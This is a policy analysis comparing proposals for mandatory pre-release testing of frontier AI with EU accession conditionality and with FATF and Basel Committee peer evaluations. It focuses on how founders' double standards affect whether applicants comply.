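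Two sets of rules have different schedules, so people often misdescribe the timing. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on sale before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the duties for "high-risk systems", such as AI for sorting job applications or assessing credit, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

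Critics who say that Europe delayed its AI law are therefore right only about the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for frontier models, so it is weak evidence about how those models are tested today. The critics still have a point, because the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that most clearly requires an assessment before sale, and the EU postponed them when they were about to apply. An applicant might wonder whether the frontier duties would survive similar lobbying.

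The AI Act requires less openness than the Call. The developer that tested its model for three weeks behind closed doors could comply with Article 55 if its methods were good enough, but it would not have met the request that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed in September. The Act also doesn't require developers to publish test results. Under the code, they publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU could therefore ask an applicant to have a law on evaluation without applying a double standard, as long as it did not also insist on public testing or full published reports.

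### Promises compared with domestic law

The table covers the main parties. "None known" means that the state has no known general law requiring tests of frontier models before release.

| Party | Signed the Call | Signed in Paris | Domestic law on tests before release | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | No | Yes, in substance: developers must evaluate the most capable models | Some summaries by developers; joint Network tests |
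| Finland, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | EU law | None known from national testers |
| Germany, Spain | Yes | No | EU law | None known from national testers |
| France | No | Yes | EU law | Joint Network tests |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | None known apart from EU rules it adopts | None known |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | None known | Joint Network tests |
| Australia, Singapore | Yes | No | None known | Joint Network tests |
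| Japan | No | Yes | No: its 2025 AI law contains no such duty | Joint Network tests |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | No: developers cooperate voluntarily | Some of AISI's findings |
| South Korea | No | No | Partly: developers must assess the risks of the largest models | Joint Network tests |
| United States | No | No | No federal duty: the framework is voluntary and unpublished | Few since June 2026 |
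| China | No | No | Partly: many public services need a security assessment | Names of registered services |

Canada is the only one of the Network's ten members that signed both declarations, and South Korea and the United States signed neither. So the founders of public testing regularly work together on methods but have no common position on whether tests should be compulsory.

The United States, whose testing changed most, has joined neither declaration and does not demand testing from others. Britain asks for independent checks and has a body that carries them out. The table therefore does not support the simplest version of the complaint about founders, that states which weakened their own testing now demand it from others.

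Canada, Australia and Singapore are more open to the charge of a double standard. Their leaders called for mandatory testing, but none of the three is known to require it. They do not yet hold other states to a testing rule, but they would if testing became a condition of entry for new members alone. That would be especially awkward for Canada, which already has a developer it could regulate, Cohere.

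China's entry shows why a condition has to name the risks that a test must cover. Under rules in force since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion, and in practice they do so before launch. Much of the assessment checks whether the service's answers break content rules, including political ones. If a coalition required only "mandatory testing before release", China might meet the condition and Britain might fail it, even though British testers have published far more about what frontier models can do in a cyberattack.

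### What Washington asked of the G20

Three weeks before the Call, the United States had taken the opposite position on a related question, whether to create new bodies to govern AI. It held the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosted ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the beginning of September. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to create such bodies, according to Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. Stan observed that the American argument was more about procedure than substance, because Washington offered no rules of its own and objected to institutions that could write any.

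The ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that all members agreed, including China and Russia, and that the text urges them to avoid new regulatory bodies and use sector-specific rules. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, also reports that the principles favour existing sector rules over new requirements. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami in December, just before Britain takes over the presidency.

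A sector-by-sector approach is poorly suited to frontier testing. A bank regulator can examine how a bank uses a model, and a medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but neither has an obvious reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. That question concerns the model before anyone has put it to a particular use. The G20 text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), does leave room for members that want to ask it. The ministers call on members to develop their own policies and preserve their sovereignty "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", and they want the principles applied flexibly.

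Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, joined a consensus against new regulatory bodies. Less than three weeks later, their leaders or ministers signed the Call, which asks the UN to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. One can reconcile the two positions, since exploring an institution is not the same as creating one, and a body that sets standards need not regulate. A sceptic would say that these governments sign whatever the host of the meeting proposes. The episode makes their signatures on the Call somewhat weaker evidence of what they would do in a negotiation with Washington.

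The European Commission's position was more consistent. At Chapel Hill, its executive vice president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, welcomed innovation but said governments would have to work together on new threats, including the recent attacks by AI models. The Commission already had a law in force and did not need a new body to apply it.

Washington's request also limits what Britain can propose next year. The Manchester Compact does not call for a new institution, and AISI already exists, so Burnham can present the plan as compatible with the Carolina Principles. That would be harder if the plan included inspections of members' testing, because a body would have to carry them out.

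### Coalitions on other terms

The United States does join AI groupings, but on the basis of trust or supplies rather than a duty to test. It took part in a G7 plan for trusted partners in June 2026 and was one of nine governments behind a declaration on supply chains in November. A government can lose another's trust over a trade dispute or an election even if its laboratory's work hasn't changed. Members of a supply-chain group mainly want to know who will sell them what, and a founder's testing record has little bearing on that.

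Washington can therefore offer other states American models and chips without requiring them to test, which avoids inviting questions about its own testing. A British or European coalition that required testing would have to compete with that offer. Canada, Japan and the other allies could join both kinds of group, but if the two conflicted, most of them would find it hard to choose the one without American models or chips.

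States that dislike Western terms altogether can turn to the 29-state World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese state media have since extended this complaint to safety. According to The Star's reprint, shortly before the Chapel Hill agreement a social media account linked to the broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

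The accusation is self-interested, but an applicant with no stake in the rivalry might find it plausible. If an American company withholds a model on safety grounds and the American government will not publish the tests, outsiders cannot easily tell caution from the pursuit of commercial or strategic advantage. The remedy is the kind of publication the Paris signatories promised.

China's offer may also appeal to governments because they want help with capacity-building. Before a UN dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, while most other groups put safety first. The American delegation, which attended at working level, talked about adoption and economic growth.

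Many governments want engineers, computers and training before they want rules. The Call seems to reflect this, because it asks for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and Kenya and South Africa signed it. A coalition that demanded testing without paying for any of it would ask poorer states to take on a cost that the rival organisation may not impose.

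## European Union enlargement: conditions that bind candidates more than members

The European Union has long asked newcomers to meet conditions that its own members did not always meet. Most countries that wanted to join after the Cold War complied, though some complained that the terms were unfair. Hungary and Poland joined in 2004 and later weakened the independent courts that membership had required, and the other members struggled to stop them.

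### What a candidate has to do

At the European Council in Copenhagen in June 1993, the leaders of the twelve member states agreed that countries in central and eastern Europe could join once they met conditions now known as the Copenhagen criteria. A candidate needed stable institutions that upheld democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and it had to respect and protect its minorities. It also needed a market economy that could withstand competition inside the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders added that the Union's capacity to absorb new members would be an important consideration, so a country could meet every condition and still have to wait.

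The obligations of EU membership include all existing EU law. Britain held the EU presidency when talks opened with Poland, Hungary and four other countries in March 1998, and it stressed that they would have to accept that law in full, a minister later told Parliament (Hansard 2000). Candidates could negotiate how long they had to adapt but could hardly negotiate the content.

Officials now divide EU law into 33 policy areas, or chapters, grouped in six clusters. The European Commission reports on each candidate every year. All member governments must agree before a cluster opens or a chapter closes, and every member must then ratify the treaty of accession. One government can therefore delay a candidate at dozens of points, for good or bad reasons.

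### Why candidates complied

*Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) drew on case studies of how candidates adopted EU rules in many policy areas, and found that an "external incentives model" explained the results best. In this model, a government adopts a rule if the reward outweighs the drawbacks, including the political ones, which can be severe if the reform threatens its hold on power. The reward has to be large and reasonably near. The government must also believe that it will get the reward if it complies and not otherwise.

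One can write the argument as a simple inequality. Let B be the value of membership to the government and C the cost of reform. Let p be the chance of admission if the government reforms, and q the chance if it does not. Reform pays when

(p − q) × B > C.

Suppose a government values membership at 100 and puts the burden of reform at 30. If reform raises its chance of admission from 10 to 90 per cent, the expected gain is 80, so the government reforms. The incentive shrinks if the government thinks members will admit it anyway for strategic reasons, because its chance of admission without reform is then higher. It also shrinks if some member seems likely to veto it whatever it does, because its chance of admission with reform is then lower.

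Slovakia illustrates both the threat of exclusion and its limits. In 1997 the EU left the country out of the first group invited to negotiate because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar treated opponents and democratic institutions. This made the threat believable to everyone else, but Mečiar did not reform, since that would have meant giving up methods that kept him in power. Voters removed his coalition in 1998, the next government reformed quickly, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbours.

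In a later review of their model, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier wrote that political reform had depended mainly on whether the EU's promise of membership and its threat to withhold it were credible, and on how much governments stood to lose by complying. For more technical rules, the clarity of the condition also mattered. Two rival explanations, that governments came to believe in the rules or that they borrowed them to solve problems at home, applied mostly where the EU had not made membership conditional on the rules. This finding is relevant to founders' conduct because hypocrisy makes it harder to persuade a government that a rule is right, but does not reduce the reward for adopting it.

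### The double standard on minorities

Minority protection was the clearest case of the EU asking more of candidates than of members. The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, listed democracy, human rights and the rule of law among the Union's founding principles, but not minority rights. Members added the rights of people belonging to minorities in the Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009, five years after most of the candidates had joined.

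The usual standard was the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. When ten countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, all except Latvia had ratified the convention. Five of the fifteen existing members had not. Belgium, Greece, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had signed without ratifying, and France had not signed. France explained that its constitution recognises one indivisible people and no minorities within it. France may have held this position sincerely, but the EU is unlikely to have accepted it from a candidate such as Estonia.

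Politicians in Estonia and Latvia complained of double standards. Both countries had large Russian-speaking populations, many of whom had no citizenship after independence in 1991. European officials pressed both governments to ease their citizenship and language rules, and the governments resisted at first but gave way on most points. In October 1998 Latvian voters approved a law that made naturalisation easier, and that December Estonia changed its rules for stateless children. In 2001 Estonia stopped requiring candidates for parliament to prove their command of the national language. Latvia did the same in 2002, though it was also under pressure from NATO.

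So the double standard did not prevent compliance when the reward was large. It may still have done some harm, since a government that considers a rule unfair has less reason to keep it after receiving the reward. Latvia ratified the convention only in 2005, when it was already a member and could have refused, which is mild evidence against this worry. Hungary and Poland provide much stronger evidence for it, though on a different subject, the independence of courts.

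### What happened after entry

The EU can refuse a candidate, but its treaties contain no power to expel a member. The leaders who approved the 2004 enlargement planned to monitor the entrants until they joined, then rely on safeguard clauses to cover unforeseen problems for three years (European Council, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2002). These clauses expired in 2007 and were never meant to deal with an elected government that dismantled the checks on its own power. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had been sceptical about the period after accession, partly because candidates had often adopted rules only superficially.

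Once countries joined, the EU lost more leverage over the political criteria than over ordinary EU law. The Commission can still take a member to court for breaking ordinary law, and in the first years after 2004 the new members broke single-market rules less often than the old ones. But in Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, extended its influence over courts and the media, and Poland's Law and Justice party did much the same after 2015. Neither country could plausibly have joined the EU in that condition.

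The treaty's main remedy is Article 7, which lets four-fifths of the member governments declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the Union's values. Governments can suspend the member's rights, including its vote, only after the leaders of all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.

The Commission began an Article 7 case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018. An accused state cannot vote on its own case, but Poland and Hungary could vote on each other's, and each promised to protect the other. Because sanctions depended on unanimity, this was enough to block them. The unanimity rule does not explain all of the delay, because the other governments held hearings for years without taking even the preliminary vote, which needed only four-fifths of them.

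### Withholding money

Members used the budget to get around the veto. Regulation 2020/2092, which they adopted with the Parliament on 16 December 2020, allows governments to withhold EU funds if breaches of the rule of law put the budget at risk. They decide by qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of the members representing 65 per cent of the population, so two governments cannot protect each other with a veto. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court and lost in February 2022.

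The EU also made other payments conditional on reform. Press reports about Hungary often run together three sums that the EU withheld under different rules:

| Money for Hungary | Amount | The EU's concern | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional funds under the 2020 regulation | About €6.3 billion | Corruption and weak control of EU spending | Governments released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
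| Other regional funds | About €10.2 billion | Mainly the independence of judges | The Commission released the money in December 2023; a court case followed |
| Post-pandemic recovery fund | About €10 billion | Courts and corruption | The Commission partially cleared the payment in November 2026 |

Governments imposed the measures under the 2020 regulation in December 2022. They suspended 55 per cent of the commitments in three programmes and barred new EU commitments to the public interest trusts that run many Hungarian universities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026). Orbán made some concessions but did not change course. A European Parliament resolution (2025) cites the Commission's finding that Hungary had made progress on only one of the previous year's key recommendations.

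The release of frozen EU funds to Hungary in December 2023 did more damage to the EU's credibility than the slow pace of reform. The Commission approved it on 13 December, shortly before a meeting of EU leaders, in a decision that remained unpublished, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. Orbán then stopped blocking the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected a connection, according to *EU Advocate General* (2026) by Daniel Freund, a member of that parliament and a long-standing critic of Orbán. The Commission maintained that Hungary had passed the judicial reforms it required.

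Parliament sued, and in February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the EU's highest court, proposed that the judges annul the Commission's decision to pay. As the Court of Justice's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises, she reasoned that the Commission may not pay until reforms are in force and working. The Commission must also show that the state has met each condition, so that courts and citizens can check. An AI coalition that admitted a state based on unpublished tests would fail that standard.

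### Hungary and Poland in late 2026

Both countries changed course when voters replaced their governments. In Hungary, Péter Magyar won a landslide in April 2026 after campaigning to recover the frozen money. In May he and Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion. Zsiros (2026), in *Hungary says it has met all conditions to unlock full €10bn EU*, reports that parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer to meet 27 "super milestones" and over 100 ordinary ones before the 31 August deadline. The new government also took Hungary into the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget.

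Governments lifted the 2022 measures on 13 October, as Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports. Hungary probably lost the missing €2.1 billion for good, because commitments expire if they stay suspended too long. The Commission cleared part of the recovery payment on 20 November, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

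The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open. The largest group in the European Parliament, the centre-right EPP, says Hungary no longer breaches the Union's values and wants to close the case (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*). The Socialists want more reforms first. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) describes the dispute as entangled in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, which has no obvious connection to judicial independence.

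Poland went through the same change earlier and on easier terms. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023. Within three months the Commission had cleared the way for up to €137 billion, relying heavily on a plan for judicial reforms that parliament had not yet passed. It closed the Article 7 case in May 2024. Two successive presidents close to Law and Justice, Andrzej Duda and Karol Nawrocki, then obstructed much of the plan, but payments continued. A payment of €7.2 billion that the Commission approved in 2026 would bring Poland's total from the recovery fund to €34.15 billion of a possible €54.71 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU gives green light for €7.2 billion payment to Poland* (2026).

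The Commission had some reason to trust Tusk's government, which could not overrule the president. But the Commission rewarded Poland for the government's intentions, which would not have been enough under Ćapeta's standard because it requires results.

It is hard to say how much the frozen money affected either election. Magyar made it a campaign issue, so it probably helped him, but voters also had complaints about prices, public services and corruption. At most, the Hungarian case suggests that withholding money can give an opposition something to promise. That took more than three years, and the freeze did little to change the government behaviour that had caused the problem.

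### Whether backsliding weakened the terms for current candidates

The evidence on today's candidates is thin, because the EU's promise lost credibility for several reasons at about the same time. In the best-known disappointment, North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to satisfy Greece, which did its government enormous political damage, and France blocked its membership talks later that year. Bulgaria blocked them again in 2020 over history and language. Neither veto had much to do with Hungary or Poland. Any government in the region could conclude that p was lower than the EU claimed.

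Hungary's backsliding affected candidates more directly through its powers as a member. From 2019 to 2024 the enlargement commissioner was Olivér Várhelyi, Orbán's nominee. In 2023 the European Parliament called for an iniquiry into whether he had played down democratic reform in candidate countries. Orbán's government then blocked Ukraine's progress towards membership for 17 months. Magyar lifted that veto in June 2026, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Hungary lifts 17-month veto on Ukraine's EU membership bid* (2026) reports. He did so after the two countries reached an agreement on minority rights, according to TVP World, so a dispute over minorities had again held up a candidate, this time because of one member's demands.

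Ukraine's conduct during the veto is evidence that the conditions still worked. In July 2025 its parliament put two anti-corruption bodies under the control of the prosecutor general. After street protests and warnings from the EU, parliament restored the bodies' independence within about ten days. Ukraine badly wanted membership and also needed European money for its defence, so a candidate with less need of either might have held out longer. But Ukraine's leaders are not known to have defended the law by pointing to Hungary's record.

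On this evidence, backsliding members did more harm by using their votes than by setting a bad example. A candidate can accept an unfair rule if it expects a reward for complying, but a member that broke the rule can veto that reward.

### What carries over to an AI coalition

The EU's experience is encouraging for a founder with an imperfect record, but it depends on a reward that no AI coalition offers. EU membership brings access to a single market of about 450 million people, the right to live and work across it, and often large subsidies. Britain currently offers its partners expertise, staff exchanges and joint evaluations, which are useful but would not persuade a government to rewrite its constitution.

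Suppose again that the cost of compliance is 30 and that reform raises the chance of admission by 80 percentage points. If joining an AI coalition is worth 40 to the applicant, the expected gain from complying is 32, just enough to satisfy the inequality. If the founders' record makes the applicant doubt their promises, and the increase in its chances drops to 70 points, the expected gain is only 28 and the applicant stays out. The same loss of trust would leave an EU candidate with an expected gain of 70, still far more than the cost. A coalition that offers a small reward will therefore lose applicants at a much lower level of hypocrisy.

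An AI coalition would also depend more on persuasion than the EU does. Schimmelfennig, in *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, names market power and supranational regulation as the most important conditions of the EU's influence abroad. A coalition with neither would have to persuade applicants that testing is right, or at least in their own interest, and a founder that had stopped testing would be a poor advocate.

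The EU could also manage without any particular candidate, since none accounted for most of the single market. But a testing coalition badly needs the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The United States already has the models, so it would gain the least from joining and could bargain for the loosest terms.

Another difference is that EU members were already bound by nearly all the law they asked candidates to adopt, though minority protection was an exception. If Britain or Canada required a newcomer to have a testing law, the double standard would apply to the main condition of entry.

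The comparison with the EU holds best after admission. Founders never have to pass the entry test, and if an AI coalition required unanimity to suspend a member, any two backsliding founders could protect each other, as Hungary and Poland did. Delay would also do more harm in an AI coalition. EU governments first used the budget regulation against Hungary two years after adopting it, and AI developers released several generations of models in the two years to December 2026.

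## Financial standards: founders graded by the rules they apply to others

The two main bodies that set financial standards are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets capital rules for banks. Their founders are examined regularly and the results are public, whereas the EU's founders never took its entry test. The United States and the European Union have each received at least one bad grade in these examinations.

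### How FATF grades and lists countries

The G7 created FATF at its Paris summit in 1989, and eight other countries and the European Commission took part from the beginning. FATF's 40 recommendations range from checking bank customers to freezing terrorists' assets. They are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, as members of FATF or of one of nine regional bodies.

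In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries study a country's laws and then visit to question officials and businesses. They grade the country's rules on each FATF recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also grade 11 outcomes, such as the successful prosecution of money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can therefore get a good grade for a law and a bad one for its results. FATF's members adopt the report, and FATF publishes every grade.

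FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. The "grey list" is for those that have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The "black list" consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in late 2026. FATF can't fine anyone, but big banks adjust their risk practices to its findings. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, therefore considers the banks unofficial enforcers. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

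The United States helps to impose these costs. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) tells American banks to consider FATF's lists when they review their policies, as it did on 30 October 2026 in a notice carried by Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FinCEN also exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

### Who owns an American company

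Suppose a foreign official takes a $2 million bribe and pays an agent to form a Delaware company, and the company buys a flat in Miami. The police can find the company's name in the property records, but Delaware's company register may not tell them who owns it. To solve this problem, FATF's Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that authorities can find out in good time who a company's beneficial owner is, meaning the real person who owns or controls it.

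FATF criticised American efforts to collect company ownership information in 2006, according to ACAMS's *FATF Set to Criticize and Praise US AML Efforts in Mutual Evaluation*. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible grade both for its rules on company ownership and for their results. Its report, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, found "serious gaps" in the law that kept authorities from getting accurate ownership information in time. The rest of the report was much more favourable. The United States earned the top grade on four outcomes, including all three on the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and convicted more than 1,200 people a year of money laundering.

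*FATF glosses over Delaware once more* (Hamblin, 2016) argued that even this assessment was too kind, complaining that the assessors came largely from America's close intelligence allies and that Delaware was far more opaque than Switzerland. The ownership grades are hard to reconcile with a whitewash, though the assessors could still have been generous elsewhere.

Americans who wanted a new law used the bad grade to argue for it. The Department of Justice's *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes US Anti Money Laundering* said the United States lagged behind its partners and pressed for legislation on ownership. The American Bankers Association, whose members wanted the government to collect ownership information, said the report supported its case for official registries (ABA Banking Journal (2016)).

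The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The act requires most companies to tell FinCEN who owns at least 25 per cent of them or exercises substantial control. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database closed to the public. Companies had to start reporting on 1 January 2024 and to report any change within 30 days.

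Less than three months later, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) raised the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24, crediting the act and a separate rule, in force since 2018, requiring banks to ask corporate customers who owns them. FATF expects countries to correct most weaknesses in their rules within three years, and the United States had taken more than seven. For the upgrade, FATF assessed only the rules and did not examine whether the new database helped anyone catch a criminal. The database was too new to have shown much.

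The rules changed again within a year. The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would drop the requirement for American companies and owners, and FinCEN issued an interim rule on 21 March. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the final version, which took effect on 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, so the Delaware company in the Miami example would report nothing. The foreign companies that do report may leave out any American owners.

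The administration presented the change as relief for small businesses. FinCEN also cited privacy and information security, which are real concerns in a system that collects identity documents from millions of people. But the Treasury's 2022 risk assessments described shell companies that moved money for ISIS and Hezbollah, and a foreign criminal can form a domestic company about as easily as an American can.

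### The evaluation of 2026

FATF's assessors returned in March 2026, and FATF published their report on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes its main findings. FATF called the US system "mature and highly capable" and rated nine of 11 outcomes high or substantial, but it again rated company ownership low. The assessors compared the estimated 11,667 foreign companies that would report each year with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to reach, and found no clear risk-based justification for leaving out American owners.

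| FATF decision on the United States | Rules on company ownership (Recommendation 24) | Results on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation published December 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| Upgrade of March 2024 | Largely compliant | Not assessed |
| Evaluation published December 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022 and first applied the new text to the United States in the latest evaluation, so the exemption only partly explains the fall from "largely" to "partially" compliant. The assessors also judged the law as it stood in March, before FinCEN made the exemption permanent.

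The United States is now in enhanced follow-up, so it must report back more often than a country with better grades. It has three years to complete a set of key actions, including removing the exemption for American owners. FATF's members adopted the report in October, two months after the Treasury made that exemption permanent. They normally decide by consensus, so the American delegation presumably accepted a call for its own government to reverse itself. The Treasury announced the report on 6 November under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system.

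The exemption for domestic companies is becoming harder to reverse. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from these companies before it exempted them, and it has asked the National Archives for permission to destroy the reports. The public comment period on that request closed the day before FATF published its grades. If the National Archives agrees, a future administration that wanted to comply would have to collect the reports again.

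### Two small jurisdictions on the grey list

FATF took Monaco off its grey list in October 2026, at the same meeting where it adopted the American report. Monaco has about 39,000 people and a large wealth-management business. A regional body had evaluated it and called in January 2023 for more investigations, more confiscation of criminal assets and better supervision. FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, and Monaco's tasks included punishing breaches of its ownership rules more effectively. The European Commission added it to a separate list of high-risk countries a year later. Monaco got off the grey list after strengthening its system, according to *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC off* (Prickett, 2026). Monaco therefore spent part of 2025 and 2026 enforcing its ownership rules under FATF's supervision, while the United States was repealing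 most of its own.

The Cayman Islands, a British territory, provide a closer comparison. They were on the grey list from February 2021 to October 2023, partly because they did too little to punish companies that filed inaccurate ownership information. Throughout that period, the United States had no ownership register, and FATF graded the country's rules on ownership information non-compliant.

This looks like a plain double standard, but FATF had written criteria that explain much of it. In the round of evaluations that covered all three, a country normally became a candidate for listing if it met any one of several tests:

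- It had one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
- It had one of those grades on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- It had low or moderate results on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.

In its 2016 grades, the United States had ten poor grades on the recommendations, two of them on the core six, and three low or moderate outcomes. It was far from meeting the first and third tests, but one more poor grade on the core six would have met the second. A candidate also had about a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it.

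Company ownership is not one of the six core subjects, so under these tests no country, whether the United States or Monaco, could be listed for doing badly on ownership alone. The listed jurisdictions also had other weaknesses, and FATF included ownership among the fixes it asked for. The difference in overall record at least partly justifies the unequal treatment.

However, the criteria are seriously flawed because they mainly count bad grades and give little weight to how much harm each failure does. The same gap in ownership rules is more dangerous in the country that issues the world's main currency, as FATF effectively acknowledged in 2016 when it described the risks created by the dollar's dominance. Strong American policing does not fully make up for the gap, because investigators in another country may have no way to learn who ultimately owns a Delaware company. FATF's largest members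 played a leading part in writing these criteria, under which such a failure had few consequences for them.

Membership does not protect a country from penalties. FATF has grey-listed two members, Türkiye and South Africa. FATF (2026) still lists Russia's membership as suspended since February 2023, but that decision followed the invasion of Ukraine and was unrelated to Russia's grades. In February 2000, FATF announced that it would suspend Austria, an original member, that June unless the government acted against anonymous savings accounts. Austria changed its law and remained a member.

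No G7 country has been on the grey list. Before the latest grades came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the United States ever would be, which is hard to imagine. The lists are powerful because banks fear losing access to dollars, and American regulators control much of that access. A bank in Frankfurt can easily afford extra checks on every customer from Monaco, but hardly on every customer from New York.

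The inequality that explained why EU candidates reformed also applies here. Reform determined whether Monaco stayed on the list or left it. The United States was unlikely to be listed whether it kept or dropped its ownership rule, so even a modest political downside was enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping it.

### The Basel Committee's grades for Europe and America

Central bank governors from ten large economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974. It agrees on standards for how much capital banks should have, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. These standards have no legal force until members put them into their own law, and in 2012 the committee began to check whether they had done so. A team of regulators from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, line by line, and grades them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant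 or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the committee graded the European Union materially non-compliant overall and the United States largely compliant. Nine EU states belonged to the committee, several of them founders. The reviewers found most of the 14 parts of the European rules they examined compliant or largely compliant, but two parts with large effects lowered the overall grade.

The EU's worst grade was for its rules on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The Basel standard requires banks to hold capital in case the other party to the contract becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. The reviewers also objected to several features of the rules for banks that calculate credit risk with their own models, including a discount on loans to small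 and medium-sized firms. With the discount, a €1 million loan that would normally require €80,000 of capital required about €61,000.

The EU had a reasonable defence, because it applied the Basel rules to thousands of banks, including small local lenders, while the American review covered only the rules for the largest, internationally active banks. A European savings bank might therefore have followed more of the Basel text than a similar American bank outside the review. But this does not justify the EU's exemption for derivatives, which also benefited Europe's largest banks. The American rules had material gaps too, notably on securitisation (packaging loans into securities). The Basel text relied on credit ratings in this area, but a law passed after the 2008 crisis barred American regulators from doing so.

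Some members did change their rules in response to these reviews. Regulators in Switzerland, China and Brazil corrected many differences during the reviews in 2013, though they faced no penalty, and all three received the top overall grade. A good grade may have mattered more to them because foreign regulators and investors knew less about their banks, or the corrections may have been easy to make.

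The EU left its main exceptions in place. In 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans to small firms and added another for infrastructure. It kept both, along with the exemption for derivatives, when it adopted most of the final Basel package, which began to apply in January 2025. European governments had decided that lending to small firms mattered more than a better grade, and nobody could penalize them for it.

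A founder's old grade is a poor guide to what it will do with the next rule. The United States had the better grade in 2014 but was slower with the final package. The committee agreed on that package in 2017, and members were supposed to begin applying it in January 2023, but American regulators did not publish their proposal until July 2023. After fierce opposition from banks, they announced a much softer version in September 2024. They had adopted neither version when the Trump administration took office.

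### Did other countries comply less?

In 2024 the European Commission postponed its new rules on banks' trading risks by a year because other major jurisdictions, above all the United States, had not yet settled theirs. It postponed them again in 2025. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority delayed Britain's version of the whole package of capital rules until January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable among its reasons. Both regulators still supported the standard, but they feared that their banks would lose business to American competitors with lower capital requirements.

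The evidence from FATF points the other way, though much less directly. The share of countries with satisfactory rules rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent about a decade later, according to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, while the United States was failing on company ownership for most of that period. Other countries might have improved faster if the United States had set a better example. Only 21 per cent achieved satisfactory results in practice, so many may have written laws mainly to please the assessors. No known study isolates the effect of the American failure, and the 2025 exemption is too recent for any effect to show in other countries' grades.

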